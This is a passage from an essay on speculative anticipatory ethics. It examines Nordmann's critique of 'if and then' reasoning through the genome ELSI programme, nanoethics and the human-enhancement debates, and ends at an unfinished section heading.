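# Speculative anticipatory ethics and Nordmann's charge that it "foreshortens the conditional"

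## Why did ethicists begin to judge technologies that did not yet exist?

Anticipatory ethics is the ethical assessment of a technology before it exists or before its uses have settled. Most ethics of technology starts later, after doctors begin to offer a treatment or a company puts a device on sale, when philosophers, lawyers and the public argue about how people should use it. From about 1990, a growing number of ethicists tried to assess technologies before that point. They wrote about genetic tests that no clinic yet offered, and later about implants that would improve memory and machines that would build goods atom by atom.

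Critics use the term "speculative ethics" for practical ethical assessment that rests on technological futures nobody has shown to be likely. It is hard to do anticipatory ethics without some of this because, as a writer for Oxford's Uehiro Centre, a practical ethics institute, pointed out, the less ethicists know about a technology, the more they have to speculate. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, published the best-known attack on the practice in 2007. By then ethicists had been writing about technologies that did not yet exist for well over a decade, with good reasons and substantial public funding.

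### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can still steer a technology while it is young, but they cannot predict what it will do to society. By the time its bad effects appear, it is often so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control, and it is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. For example, a city council in 1900 could easily have shaped how the motor car was used if it had known about smog and suburbs, but by 1970, when councils knew about both, cities were already full of roads.

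One half of Collingridge's dilemma, the danger of judging a technology too late, gives ethicists a motive to start earlier. The bioethicist Howard Brody jokingly called this impulse the "Hastings Mantra", after the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute. The mantra is to explore the future before science gets there, so that reflection comes before adoption. The philosopher James Moor warned in 2005 that a society which failed to look ahead would face a tsunami of technological change. Schick (2014), in *Lessons for the Future?*, a dissertation on speculative bioethics, shares Brody's doubts about the mantra and answers Moor with the other half of the dilemma. If nobody can foresee the social effects of a young technology, an ethicist who starts early lacks the facts, which is the main reason to doubt that anticipatory ethics can work.

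### An ethics budget for the genome

The first large test came with the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all of human DNA, from 1990 to 2003. James Watson, the molecular biologist who first led it, gave part of its money to research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). NHGRI (2014), the federal institute behind the project, quotes Jean McEwen, a director of the ELSI programme, as saying that the programme began "almost as an afterthought". It grew into the largest funding initiative in the history of bioethics. By Schick's account, it took three to five per cent of the project's yearly budget, about $162 million between 1991 and 2003. Its first director, Eric Juengst, wanted it to anticipate the social consequences of the research and develop policies for using the knowledge. In practice, researchers asked how genetic tests would enter medicine, how counsellors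 should explain the results, and whether insurers and employers should see them.

Schick judges the results mixed at best. Few federal policies came directly from the programme. Its working group reported on genetic privacy and insurance in 1993, and bioethicists with ELSI funding finished a draft law in 1995, but Congress did not pass an act against genetic discrimination until 2008. The delay came from legislators, after ethicists had already identified the problem and drafted a remedy, so it is weak evidence against foresight.

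Home genetic testing is the more damaging case. ELSI researchers correctly predicted that genotyping, the reading of many points in a person's DNA, would become cheap. They worried that healthy people would learn of small risks they could do nothing about, but nearly all of them pictured a doctor ordering the test. In 1995 the programme set up a task force to fit genetic tests into medical practice. In its 1997 report, the task force discouraged advertising predictive tests to the public and barely considered that a company might sell results straight to customers. Companies began doing so in 2007. By the time the Food and Drug Administration sent its warning letter to the best known of them, 23andMe, in November 2013, hundreds of thousands of people had already had their DNA read. Hardly anyone had thought of such tests when regulators could still have restricted them easily.

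Schick argues that if ethicists could miss this much about a technology whose arrival they had correctly predicted, they should expect to do worse with technologies decades away. This is persuasive as a claim about prediction, but it is much harder to say whether the money was wasted. Schick imagines a genome project run in secret and announced without warning in 2000, and asks how much worse off the public would have been. Inflated expectations might have lasted two or three years instead of ten, or there might have been panic and bad laws. Schick concedes that nobody can run the comparison.

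The programme also changed bioethics. A writer for Bioethics Today recalled that the money let people with suitable interests do work they already wanted to do, and made university bioethics centres more likely to receive further funding. The funding also came with limits on what they could ask. In their history of the programme, Dolan, Lee and Cho question whether science policy in the public interest is possible within a programme funded by a set-aside from the genome institute's own budget. According to Schick, ELSI researchers did not examine whether the genome project was a good idea, and had no way to change its direction. They took the coming technology as given and prepared rules for it. Schick calls this the regulatory mode of bioethics and contrasts it with a prophetic mode, in which people reflect on what kind of lives and society they should want. In Schick's view, speculation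 about distant technology belongs only in the prophetic mode, and bioethicists went wrong when they used it to draft policy.

### What nanotechnology promised

Nanotechnology inherited the ELSI model but gave ethicists a much less clearly defined subject than genetics had. The term covers work on matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, commonly up to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Ferrari (2010), in *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics*, notes that nearly every experimental science now handles material structured at that scale, so the definition excludes very little.

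Adam Keiper's 2007 essay in The New Atlantis, *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, distinguished more sharply between two kinds of nanotechnology research. Most researchers were making nanomaterials, which were already sold in cosmetics, stain-resistant clothing and food containers. The United States government was spending around $1.4 billion a year on this kind of research. A tiny group was working on paper and on computers towards the nanomachines that Eric Drexler had described in the 1980s. Drexler proposed molecular manufacturing, which would build objects by placing atoms precisely. A factory the size of a microwave oven might turn raw material into a laptop, and other machines might repair the body's cells and hold off ageing. This second kind of research had received no federal money.

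The boldest promises concerned human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human capacities. Officials at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American research, predicted that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science would converge and make it possible to redesign body and mind. Congress required by law that some of the nanotechnology budget fund research on societal concerns, including artificial intelligence beyond human capacity and the enhancement of human intelligence. Ethicists who wrote about these subjects were therefore doing work that the government had asked for.

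Nordmann (2007) attacks speculative ethics in *If and Then*, where he distinguishes two things called enhancement. The first consists of enhancement effects on limited human beings. Spectacles sharpen sight only while worn, and Viagra has a temporary effect on a body whose stamina stays limited. Such effects are available today, and Nordmann agrees that they deserve ethical and political attention. The second would remove the limits themselves, through unlimited lifespans, new senses or direct links between minds, and would need scientific breakthroughs that looked, in his words, "theoretically possible at best". He denies that the second is simply the next step after the first.

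Nordmann's case relies heavily on a related distinction between physical and technical possibility. Something is physically possible if it does not contradict the laws of nature, and technically possible if human beings can build it. Many things are physically possible but not technically possible, so a calculation showing that no law of nature forbids a cell-repairing machine does not show that anyone could ever build one. The physicist Richard Jones met Nordmann at a working group on enhancement near Edinburgh and reported their conversation in *Against nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines. Nordmann wanted scientists to have the courage to draw this distinction in public. He complained that, as a citizen, he was "overtaxed" if he had to prepare for everything that the laws of nature permit.

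Apart from hype, the nature of nanotechnology also led ethicists to look ahead. Reproductive medicine had given them one technique after another to judge, and they had kept up closely. Nanotechnologies, as Nordmann describes them, develop "a tool-box for technological development". Like a better lathe, they are methods for making other things. An ethicist can ask whether the particles in a sunscreen are toxic, but there is little to judge about the tool-box as a whole until somebody builds something with it. Ethicists' attention therefore drifts from existing products to whatever the tools might one day produce.

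### A gap to close

In 2003 Anisa Mnyusiwalla, Abdallah Daar and Peter Singer, at the University of Toronto, acted on this unease. They searched the literature from 1985 to September 2002 for papers on nanotechnology, screened those for ethics and social implications, and found very little serious research. They wrote that ethics was lagging behind the rapidly advancing science. They pointed to the bitter dispute over genetically modified crops, and argued that the field could avoid a moratorium on nanomaterials only by closing the gap at once.

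Many ethicists responded. Six years later, in *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) counted at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports, and complained that most of the work was too futuristic. Ferrari describes the new field's early years as a search for legitimacy, and reports that the German philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald collected four arguments for a separate "nanoethics" and rejected them. One was that so much money had gone into nanoethical questions that there must be something there to study.

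The publisher Springer launched the journal *NanoEthics* in 2007. According to Chemistry World's *Nanotechnology gets its first ethics journal*, contributors to the journal's first issue broadly agreed that bioethics and computer ethics had already addressed most of the issues, from privacy to machine intelligence. The philosopher of science Arie Rip still saw a reason to continue, because nanotechnology made the old questions more urgent by making implanted chips and microscopic robots more realistic. The strength of his argument depends on how accurate that forecast is.

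### Too early or too late?

Keiper, in The New Atlantis, thought the whole enterprise premature. Bioethicists had applied old methods to the even older practice of medicine, but nanoethicists were applying them to "hypothetical ramifications of theoretical technologies". Keiper argued that an imagined development may be impossible, or it may be possible but never happen. If it does happen, it may not happen as expected, and it will still have unintended consequences. The uncertainty grows with each step, yet Keiper found writers in the field moving from current laboratory work to futurists' most remote visions as though the second followed from the first. He thought their practical proposals were just as speculative, and asked how governments could agree on arms control for weapons that did not exist.

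In one of three letters that The New Atlantis printed in reply, Patrick Lin, who directed a small organisation called the Nanoethics Group, granted that forecasts would often be wrong. He concluded that ethicists should think through many scenarios, just as governments plan for many kinds of terrorist attack without knowing which will come. Since nobody will ever be exactly on time, he thought it better to be early. But planners know that terrorists exist and roughly what they can do, and nobody knew that much about nanofactories. Lin also thought the ethical discussion of cloning had come too late, citing the uproar over Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997. This example may count against him, because early discussion did not prevent the uproar. Schick points out that many countries had banned human cloning before Dolly, and that international bodies had been issuing statements on it since the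 mid-1980s.

Rosalyn Berne, of the University of Virginia, wrote that premature ethics would at worst have little or no effect. Keiper answered that it could do real harm, by encouraging bad applications or holding back good ones. He also asked whether the world would be better off if universities had employed automobile ethicists in 1900. The question is fair, though Lin had just named pollution and urban sprawl as effects of the car that people would have done well to anticipate.

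The historians Cyrus Mody, Patrick McCray and Jody Roberts had a better answer because it did not depend on forecasts. Much of nanotechnology, they wrote, was already old. Commercial transistors were shrinking to the nanoscale, and the microelectronics industry was over half a century old. It had left 29 sites on the federal toxic clean-up list in one Californian county, yet no cohort of professional ethicists had studied it. Keiper replied that policymakers had worried about such things for years without ethicists' help. Even so, the historians had shown that nanoethicists could study technology that already existed.

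Nordmann had begun a different line of criticism a year before Keiper's essay. In March 2006 the James Martin Institute held a forum at Oxford, "Tomorrow's People", on technologies for extending life and enhancing human beings. Miah (2006), in *Tomorrow's People, James Martin Institute, Oxford University*, a blog post written during the conference, called credibility in science a big issue for the meeting. On the first afternoon, according to IEET's *Perspectives on the New Life Technologies*, Nordmann sat on a panel with William Bainbridge, co-editor of the American report that had promoted the convergence of nanotechnology with biology, computing and cognitive science. *If and Then* grew out of Nordmann's contribution to the forum. In it he accepts that ethicists may wait until a tool-box technology produces a definite problem, as happened with the toxicity of nanoparticles, or may examine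 what is already going on, such as the promises scientists make and the way funders choose between them. But he objects to treating problems that may one day emerge as though they had already arrived.

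## What does it mean to foreshorten the conditional?

Nordmann says a writer foreshortens the conditional when they begin a sentence with a technology that is merely possible and treat it as inevitable by the end. He finds this in "if and then" statements, which open with a technology that somebody might develop one day and close with a consequence that supposedly needs attention now. *If and Then* begins with a related "if only" syndrome, which Mikael Hård and Andrew Jamison describe in *Hubris and Hybrids* (2005). People have long told themselves that if only they could tame one more force of nature, they would be far richer and more capable. Nordmann thinks the "if and then" syndrome makes this older habit worse.

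Sometimes a writer foreshortens the conditional by changing a single word. The writer observes that if enhancement technologies become real, society will have to decide who has a right to them, then warns that unless ethicists settle the matter soon, nobody will be ready when the technologies arrive. The writer has replaced "if" with "when" without any new evidence. Nordmann found a similar shift in a brochure that Ivan Amato wrote for the US government in 1999. Amato mentioned the claim that nanobiology would let people live longer, then asked how many more people the Earth could sustain. Arie Rip, in conversation with Nordmann, called this the "reification of a possible future", which means treating one imagined outcome as already on its way.

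People who oppose a technology can foreshorten the conditional as easily as people who want it. A critic who condemns a coming race of immortals has accepted that such a race will exist. Nordmann therefore calls debates about enhancement "future friendly" even when participants reject that future with moral outrage.

### From a question about ageing to a charge of murder

Nordmann's clearest example concerns ageing. He accepts that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the means was a kind of murder. He objects to the foreshortened version of this in debate, in which anyone who doubts that biomedical research can bring immortality within a relevant period is already complicit in murder, and everyone must support the research however remote its chance of success.

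The original conditional ends in an open question, but anyone who uses the foreshortened version assumes the answer. A doctor who withholds a working drug from a dying patient may well be guilty of something. But a scientist who says the drug will not work is making a factual claim, and if the claim is true, no patient has lost a treatment. Anyone who uses the foreshortened version is also accusing the sceptical scientist of the doctor's offence.

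Talk of immortality had not always sounded respectable. A few decades earlier, the hope of it rested on cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, and public ethical debate went little further than wishing the customers well. Nordmann thinks the word "nano" made the same hope sound authoritative.

Nordmann cites as evidence Aubrey de Grey, a biological theorist who campaigns for research to end ageing. The remark comes from an interview that Miller and Wilsdon published in 2006 as *The man who wants to live forever*. De Grey told them that he saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing one by defeating ageing. He called the elimination of ageing humanity's "primary duty", and wanted policymakers to think about it while scientists were still testing the therapies on mice. But he did not accuse doubters of murder, and he said he was not talking about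 immortality, since people would still die in accidents.

De Grey also gave a forecast with costs and dates. He wanted about £50 million a year for ten years to develop therapies that would let mice with a normal lifespan of three years live to five, even if treatment began at age two. He expected transferring the therapies to humans to take another fifteen years. The forecast may have been wildly optimistic, but de Grey at least saw that he needed one. The main objection to it is that he had too little evidence for his timetable. The accusation of complicity in murder is Nordmann's own wording, which states more sharply where he thinks such talk leads.

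Ageing researchers still use de Grey's comparison in a more careful form. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, a 2026 review, criticises "gerontologiphobia", an irrational hostility to research on slowing ageing itself. Some people fear that anti-ageing drugs would create a large population of ill and unhappy old people. The review replies that, by the same logic, they should want to stop research on heart attacks and cancer. This is a good answer to that fear, whether or not the drugs ever work. But it gives no reason to expect that they will, and someone who merely doubts it is not being inconsistent.

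Nordmann's other examples follow the same pattern:

- If engineers can connect brains directly to machines, the machines will read minds and threaten privacy.
- If molecular manufacturing arrives within twenty to fifty years, societies must reorganise their economies for an age of global abundance.
- If intelligent machines come to act more and more on their own, legislators must change criminal codes to hold the machines responsible.
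- If diagnostic chips and genetic screening become standard practice, many more people will learn of diseases that no doctor can treat.

These examples are not equally far-fetched. The screening example was half true when Nordmann published it, since companies began selling home genetic tests that year. His objection is instead that the predicament already exists for every incurable illness, and he thinks the example is popular because it flatters nanomedicine by assuming the field will vastly increase diagnostic power. He acknowledges that the philosophers James Moor and John Weckert raised the mind-reading example with many qualifications, noting that thoughts might be difficult to read, while signs of anger or sexual arousal might be rather easy to pick up. He found much less caution at a conference of lawyers and data-protection experts in November 2006.

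### The missing premises

With T for the technology and Q for the ethical question, the reasoning in an if-and-then statement runs as follows:

1. If people develop T, Q will arise.
2. T is possible.
3. So Q may arise.
4. So people should work on Q now.

The first three lines form a valid argument. Logicians write □ for "in every possible case" and ◇ for "in at least one possible case". Together, □(T → Q) and ◇T imply ◇Q, which is line 3. They do not imply that Q will arise. Line 4 does not follow either, because it is a claim about how people should spend their time, which the first three lines do not address.

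To reach line 4, a writer has to show that T is likely enough, and will come soon enough, to matter to people deciding what to do today. The writer also has to show that working on Q now is better than waiting until people know more about T. Finally, what ethicists conclude now must still fit the form T eventually takes. The genome project's ethicists were right that cheap genotyping was coming, but their advice did not fit the home tests that companies later sold.

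People often leave out premises when they reason from a possibility to an action, and usually this is harmless. Suppose a dam may be cracked, and the village below will flood if it bursts. The villagers should inspect the dam today, and they would be foolish to start by debating who should own the land after the flood. Nordmann similarly says in a footnote that foreshortening also consists in skipping the present conditions that alone determine whether the "if" can come true.

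In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher who studies risk, calls the wider class of reasoning the mere possibility argument, which draws a conclusion only from the fact that an action could lead to some outcome. Hansson observes that both sides of the nanotechnology debate used it. Opponents said that nobody should develop nanotechnology because it could end in disaster, and enthusiasts said that everybody must because it could solve many of humanity's problems. If the same kind of premise supports both conclusions equally well, it cannot settle which is right. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson grants that such arguments can seem hard to refute at first, and uses examples to show how science and careful analysis together can defeat them.

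The problem gets worse when a story has several steps. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that molecular manufacturing works within the period, a 0.5 chance that it brings global abundance if it works, and a 0.5 chance that abundance, if it comes, requires the economic reform that ethicists have in mind. The chance of the whole story is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or one in eight. If the first step has only a 0.1 chance, the chance of the whole story falls to 0.025, or one in forty. These numbers are only illustrative, and Nordmann gives none himself, but they show how a writer can make each step sound like an even bet and still end up with an unlikely story.

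The calculation gives the chance of only one sequence of events, but the same ethical question could arise in another way. Ordinary brain scanners, for example, could raise worries about mental privacy even if nobody wore an implant. If two independent routes each had a one-in-eight chance of leading to the same question, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (7/8)², or about 0.23. An ethicist may therefore identify a real problem despite predicting the wrong technology. Even a small chance may deserve some attention if enough is at stake, and Nordmann's disagreement with the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord is partly about this.

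In *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, the philosopher Sergio Urueña (2022) separates two mistakes that Nordmann's account treats as one. He breaks two of the examples into a technology X, a future Y that X is supposed to cause, and an issue A that people must supposedly deal with. In the brain example, X is a direct interface, Y is a world where machines read minds, and A is the invasion of privacy. In the manufacturing example, X is molecular manufacturing, Y is abundance, and A is the need for a new economic order. In each case, the writer assumes that X will soon exist and that X will bring about Y. The second assumption needs its own evidence, because a paralysed patient could use a brain implant to spell out words without any machine reading the patient's mind.

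Urueña also argues that people can reify a perfectly plausible future. Suppose a city government asks which nanotechnologies it should promote to make the city sustainable. The future it imagines is plausible, but the government has already assumed that somebody will or must develop nanotechnology, and has chosen a technical solution to a problem that is also political and cultural. This is an important correction to Nordmann, because it means that better forecasts would not stop people from reifying futures. Someone who correctly gives a future an 80 per cent chance, and then plans as though nothing else could happen, has still dropped the "if". Urueña thinks some reification is unavoidable when people set goals, and objects only when they do it without examining their assumptions.

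### How careful writers lose the "if"

Nordmann takes several of his examples from people who are not uncritical enthusiasts. In January 2006 Madeleine Bunting wrote in the Guardian about a prediction that in thirty years people would have a life expectancy of 110 and routinely use memory enhancements and brain implants. Bunting assured readers that this was not far-fetched, because it was the most conservative of a range of scenarios under discussion. Nordmann points out that this defends the prediction only by citing wilder ones. Bunting had not based the assessment on consulting cognitive scientists or medical researchers.

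James Wilsdon, one of de Grey's interviewers, worked at the think-tank Demos and wanted the public to have a say in how technology developed. Yet in half a sentence he described enhancement technologies as moving from science fiction to the laboratory and then to the market, as though each stage led to the next. In the introduction to *Better Humans?*, a Demos anthology, he and Paul Miller discussed hype for about three pages. They then made three practical recommendations, all of which took ever more radical enhancement for granted. Nordmann thinks their first recommendation should have been to find out what new capabilities people might actually face. This seems right, and it would have taken Demos very little effort.

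Other writers rely on graphs of accelerating progress that extend Moore's law to technology as a whole. Moore's law is the computer industry's rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It held partly because the industry used it as a roadmap and worked to keep up with it. Technology in general has no comparable roadmap, and Nordmann says that academic historians of technology give the graphs no credence. Writers can still use them to turn "if present trends continue" into a virtual assurance, as Nordmann found in a workshop's projections for brain-computer interfaces.

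### What to do about a problem that may emerge

Nordmann describes three strategies an ethicist can use for technologies that are still taking shape. The first is to study what is already present, such as hype, funding choices, and the visions of the future in calls for research proposals. The second is to wait for a definite problem, such as nanoparticle toxicity. The third, the if-and-then syndrome, is to treat issues that may emerge as if they had already emerged.

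Toxicity is not a very good argument for waiting. Manufacturers were already selling nanomaterials in cosmetics and food containers while ethicists discussed the risks, so some of the exposure had already happened. The scheme also has no obvious place for technologies like genotyping in 1995, which was not yet a consumer product but was clearly getting cheaper. The falling price gave ethicists good reason to look beyond current practice, and they could have done so without pretending that home tests had already arrived.

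Nordmann's treatment of global warming suggests that he would allow for such cases. He says that publics and politicians first convinced themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible. They did not have to assume any new capability or scientific breakthrough. Then they looked for political, cultural and technical ways to slow or stop the trend, though he doubted that they were doing enough. He considers the claim that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if current warming trends continue. This claim has the same grammar as an if-and-then statement, but it led people to ask whether there was reason to believe that the trend would continue, and whether anybody could prevent it. Both questions concern past and present conditions. Nordmann remarks that nobody was calling for an ethics of life in "a world-under-water".

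He goes a little too far with this last remark. People on low-lying coasts do need to think about where they will live if the sea rises, and planners who help them have not been taken in by science fiction. Their work makes sense because there is strong evidence that the sea will rise. So the important difference is in the evidence, rather than the grammar or how strange the future would be.

### Plumbing, spectacles and vaccines

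A writer can also make radical enhancement seem close by counting every human invention as enhancement. Nordmann calls this conflation and finds it in two defenders of enhancement, the American bioethicist Arthur Caplan and the British philosopher John Harris. Caplan's best-known statement of the idea is in the Demos anthology, where, as spiked's *Can technology make us more or less human?* (2006) reported, he defended the wish for more strength, speed and intelligence and offered farming, plumbing and clothes as earlier attempts to satisfy it. Harris makes a similar case in *Enhancing Evolution* (2007). According to a hostile review in The New Atlantis (2008), he delights in pointing out that people with books and glasses, let alone pacemakers, are already enhanced. The review also reports his view that enhancement has the same goal as education, so if one is good, the other must be too.

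Nordmann calls Caplan's remark "plainly wrong on three counts". First, farmers and plumbers made the world more manageable for people whose powers stayed limited, and did not try to transcend human nature. Second, their technologies did change human values and identities, but they also created new dependencies, kinds of ignorance and threats to survival, so the changes were hardly steady progress towards transcendence. Third, Caplan confuses public works and education with the technical upgrading of individuals, who would then no longer need to use their ingenuity to get the most out of limited resources.

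These are reasonable points about the history of technology, but Caplan was partly answering a different question. In *Is It Ethical to Use Enhancement Technologies*, Caplan and Elliott (2004) had debated whether medicine should make people "better than well". Caplan's opponents thought that enhancement would violate or even destroy human nature. He challenged them to say what human nature was and why they took it to be static, when people had always tinkered with themselves with the help of clothing, telescopes, computers and aeroplanes. The examples are fair here, because if human beings have always changed along with their tools, it is harder to condemn a new tool simply because it would change them. But they don't show that anyone can build the new tool. They mislead only when a writer uses them to suggest that unlimited lifespans naturally follow from earlier improvements such as drains.

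The philosopher Carl Elliott, on the other side of that debate, complained that Caplan had rebutted "a small group of conservative critics" to which Elliott did not belong. Nordmann similarly accuses Caplan and Harris of building a straw man, a sceptic who denies the obvious fact that human beings have always changed with their technologies. Elliott worried about products that companies were already selling, such as Fen-Phen, a diet drug that its manufacturer, Wyeth, marketed as a treatment for obesity. Wyeth later set aside more than $16 billion to compensate patients who had developed heart-valve disease and high blood pressure in the lungs. Elliott could criticise enhancement on these grounds without making any forecast.

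Nordmann's alternative to Caplan's view depends on his distinction between enhancement effects on limited people and the removal of the limits themselves. To answer likely counterexamples, he classes pacemakers, vaccinations, memory-enhancing drugs and deep-brain stimulation as mere enhancement effects, along with an experiment in which the engineer Kevin Warwick connected nervous systems electronically. In his view, all of these help vulnerable people get further with the little they have. He adds that better public health has raised life expectancy but has not changed the human lifespan.

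Vaccination is the hardest of these cases for Nordmann. Döbler and Carbon (2021), in *Vaccination against SARS-CoV-2*, compared several definitions of human enhancement and concluded that a vaccine can qualify, because it gives the body an ability it does not naturally have. The 67 people they asked regarded vaccination as neither a clear nor a poor example of enhancement. Nordmann had introduced enhancement effects as typically temporary, with spectacles as his first example, but a vaccination cannot be removed as spectacles can.

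Two years later, the same psychologists drew a distinction similar to Nordmann's but put the boundary in a different place. In *Adapting Ourselves, Instead of the Environment*, Döbler and Carbon (2023) reserve the term enhancement for technology that merges with its user, either physically, as an implant or a drug does, or psychologically, as a tool can when it comes to feel like part of the person using it. On this account, pacemakers and perhaps well-worn spectacles would count as adapting ourselves, although Nordmann uses both as examples of technology that leaves human limits in place. Döbler and Carbon also cite the philosopher Allen Buchanan's point that literacy and agriculture profoundly influenced human skills and biology. If Buchanan is right, Caplan's example of agriculture was better than Nordmann allowed.

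It is also hard to say what a limit is. *Human enhancement*, a review of genetic engineering and evolution, points out that what people regard as a human limitation depends on their environment and can shift over time with social norms. Poor eyesight is a serious limitation for someone who has to read all day, but perhaps a minor one for someone who never reads. If limits shift in this way, it will often be unclear whether a device has removed one or only helped somebody live with it.

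Nordmann answers that he is distinguishing between attitudes to technology, not between larger and smaller changes to human beings. Some people accept that they are vulnerable and look for tools and social arrangements that will help, while others regard vulnerability as an unfortunate accident and expect technology to abolish it. On this reading, a vaccine is not a counterexample, however long it lasts, because doctors give it to people they know are vulnerable. But we can't tell from someone's attitude whether a technology will work. A researcher who accepts human vulnerability may be pursuing something impossible, and one who dreams of immortality may produce a useful drug. The distinction therefore helps us criticise what people hope for, but not identify which futures are too incredible to discuss. For that, Nordmann needs his other distinction, between what the laws of nature permit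 and what human beings can build.

Some defenders of enhancement come close to Nordmann on the practical question. The introduction to *Human Enhancement Ethics*, a collection of essays from both sides of the debate, favours the view that there is nothing special about enhancement and that people should judge it case by case, using the "messy criteria" of practical ethics. Nordmann would not accept that enhancement is nothing special, but judging a case requires details, and a technology that nobody knows how to build has very few. In *Normal Human Variation*, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) support enhancement but find it unfortunate that so much of the debate concerns interventions that would radically transform human capacities, since these are unlikely in the near future and may not be feasible. They would rather discuss changes within the normal human range, which they think could still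 have a radical impact on people's lives.

### Looking at what funders already assume

Near the end of *If and Then*, Nordmann asks whether his criticism also rules out reasonable extrapolations from current developments. He replies that ethicists can identify the reasonable ones without examining the extrapolated scenarios, for example by seeing which scenarios underwrite currently funded research. An ethicist assessing a life-extension programme does not have to decide whether cell-repairing robots are more plausible than better public health and less obesity. If biologists in a funded programme treat the cell as a factory whose machinery breaks down and can be repaired, they are already challenging a certain idea of what a human being is. The ethicist can discuss that challenge without endorsing any forecast.

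This method is attractive because the evidence already exists in grant applications, funding calls and laboratories. It also lets an ethicist examine a wild idea without vouching for it. In 2005 de Grey could not get mainstream scientific funding, and much of the money for life-extension research came from Silicon Valley millionaires and other wealthy philanthropists. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) reports that Jeff Bezos, Yuri Milner and Sam Altman have since funded anti-ageing research. By Nordmann's test, the assumptions behind that research are a proper subject for ethics. The test cannot show that the research will succeed, because rich people can be as credulous as anyone else. The head of one start-up told the magazine, "We don't work in mice. We work in billionaires", about a "water-based drink" that is supposed to reverse cellular ageing.

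Nordmann's reply is also hard to reconcile with what he says about global warming. He claims that it is not important whether anyone can distinguish better from worse ways of constructing scenarios. Yet he praises the public response to warming because people checked whether the trend was real before acting on it, which is a way of telling a good extrapolation from a bad one. In a footnote he explains that a reasonable extrapolation appears in a physical model as a natural consequence of conditions that humans have created, but someone then has to judge whether the model is good.

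The genome project is a more serious problem for Nordmann. Its ethicists worked inside a funded programme and knew what its scientists and doctors expected, but they missed home testing because it came from companies outside the programme. Even an ethicist who had read every grant application the genome institute received would have needed some imagination to foresee test kits sent by post.

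## Does discussing remote technologies harm the handling of present problems?

In *If and Then*, Nordmann calls ethical concern a scarce resource, which people waste on incredible futures. His complaint is that remote subjects displace present ones. An ethicist who spent a month in 1995 imagining genetic tests sold by post would have used the time well, but Nordmann thinks most speculation turns out worse than this. Critics often add a complaint about credibility, that ethicists make a doubtful promise look real by discussing it seriously.

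Discussing a remote technology can take up ethicists' time and can make the technology more believable, and either harm can occur without the other. A philosopher who writes about mind-reading machines for ten years but has no readers uses up that time without making the machines more believable to anyone. A well-known ethicist who spends an afternoon warning about them in a newspaper interview may persuade thousands of people that the machines are coming.

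### The new gap

Nordmann and Rip made both complaints in their 2009 commentary. The Toronto researchers had warned in 2003 that ethics lagged behind the science. Nordmann and Rip thought that ethicists had since gone so far ahead that there was a new gap between their futuristic subjects and the gradual developments that mattered more. They blamed this partly on demand from research programmes, which wanted ethicists to build trust, involve the public and anticipate objections. Ethicists responded with "an over-supply of speculative ethics". Nordmann and Rip also blamed a professional habit, since philosophers have always used hypothetical cases to think about right and wrong. They accepted that ethics has to work this way, but when the cases involve nanotechnology, readers may think philosophers are describing something that is actually happening.

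Patrick Lin and his co-editors defended early reflection in a 2007 collection on nanoethics. They granted that advanced nanotechnology might be a remote possibility, but thought it would be so disruptive that raising irrelevant concerns would be better than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this ignores the opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same time and money. An irrelevant paper uses up money spent on its author's salary and takes the place of a more useful paper the author could have written. Their reply does not settle whether very high stakes could justify this use of resources, as the philosopher Rebecca Roache had argued in reply to Nordmann.

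Nordmann and Rip gave two examples of what ethicists were missing. Ethicists wrote about privacy in a world where machines routinely read thoughts, but mostly overlooked the electrodes that doctors were already using to treat Parkinson's disease, which can also alter a patient's mood. Ethicists also worried about diagnosing untreatable diseases. Nordmann and Rip answered that more data doesn't help doctors diagnose a disease unless somebody can link the data to it, and that geneticists had found such links hard to establish. Nanotechnology would soon help doctors monitor patients remotely, which was likely to transform relations between patients, doctors and hospitals, but nanoethicists had written relatively little about it.

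Nordmann and Rip proposed two remedies. The first was for ethicists to discuss the quality of promises by asking which predictions were plausible enough to merit reflection and action. Few people had any incentive to check these promises, and no institution held anyone accountable for their claims. They suggested starting with how journalists, university press offices and scientists represented the field. The second remedy was to stop treating nanotechnology as a single technology. Antibacterial surfaces, smaller semiconductors, regenerative medicine and drug design raise different ethical questions. Scientists who found it hard to respond to grand claims about the next industrial revolution might have something useful to say about each of these.

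As well as neglect, Nordmann and Rip worried that people frightened by the most futuristic visions might become suspicious of all nanoscience, including work that deserves no suspicion.

### When does one subject crowd out another?

Remote subjects displace present ones only if three things are true. The supply of ethical work must be fixed, or at least grow too slowly to cover both. Both must draw on the same supply, so that time spent on one is taken from the other. And ethicists who gave up remote subjects would have to turn to something better, and somebody would have to use the results.

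The supply of nanoethics was not fixed, since it grew rapidly between 2003 and 2009. Suppose a field produces 20 papers a year, all on present problems. Excitement about remote technologies attracts money, and the field now produces 100 papers a year, of which 60 are speculative. The number on present problems has doubled, from 20 to 40. Nordmann could still object that the 60 speculative papers should have been about something else. But if funders paid for the extra 80 papers only because they were excited about remote technologies, then without the speculation the field would still produce only 20.

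It is also unclear how easily ethicists can switch subjects. A philosopher who stopped writing about mind reading might turn to free will rather than hospital sensors. Nordmann and Rip showed that present subjects were available, but not that people writing about remote ones would have chosen them instead. Ethicists had also neglected the microelectronics industry's toxic sites before nanoethics existed, so something other than speculation must explain that neglect.

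Even good work on a present problem can go unused, as the bioethicists' draft law against genetic discrimination did for more than a decade. Having more ethicists work on genetic privacy during those years might have achieved very little.

None of this refutes the opportunity-cost argument, but it means critics have to compare ethicists' work with what the same people and money would otherwise have produced, which is much harder than pointing to a neglected subject.

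### What did nanoethicists write about?

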